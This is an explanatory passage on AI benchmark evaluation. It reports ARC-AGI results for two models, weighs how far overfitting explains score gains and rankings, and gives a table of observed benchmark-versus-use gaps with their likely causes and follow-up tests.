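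In ARC Prize's recent results on three generations of reasoning puzzles, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the first two but only 2.6% on the third. Training for the older tests could explain Inkling's low score on ARC-AGI-3, but that test is also interactive and much harder for weaker models. Fable's high scores on all three are some evidence of broader ability, although its developer may have trained for this type of puzzle, and the harness can strongly affect ARC-AGI-3 scores.

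Overfitting probably explains a modest part of the progress in benchmark scores but a large part of how some models rank. Strong models outperform weak ones too consistently across tests for overfitting to explain most of the difference. But when two models have similar scores, inflating one score by 5 or 10 points is enough to change their order. Overfitting therefore matters more to a buyer choosing between two such models than to someone comparing current models with those of two years ago.

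### Choosing the next test

More than one of these patterns can appear in the same gap. The evaluator should start with whichever test is cheapest to run.

| Observed pattern | Likeliest cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models all lose about the same | Harder or different cases in use | Reweight the test to match the real mix of cases |
| The gap existed from the benchmark's first results | The benchmark measures something else | Compare its scores with expert judgments of the intended work |
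| Copies with equal scores behave differently in use | Underspecification | Train more copies and test them on the missing cases |
| Repeated runs of one task disagree | Unreliability | Count only tasks that succeed on every run |
| Experienced users succeed where others fail | Poor use of the model | Have an expert repeat the failed requests |
| Judged work is good but the company's output barely changes | Slow adoption | Measure how often staff use the model for suitable tasks |
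| The gap grew, and the new model falls well below the line for untargeted ones | Overfitting | Try new private tasks and altered versions of both old and new tasks, as with MaxxBench |
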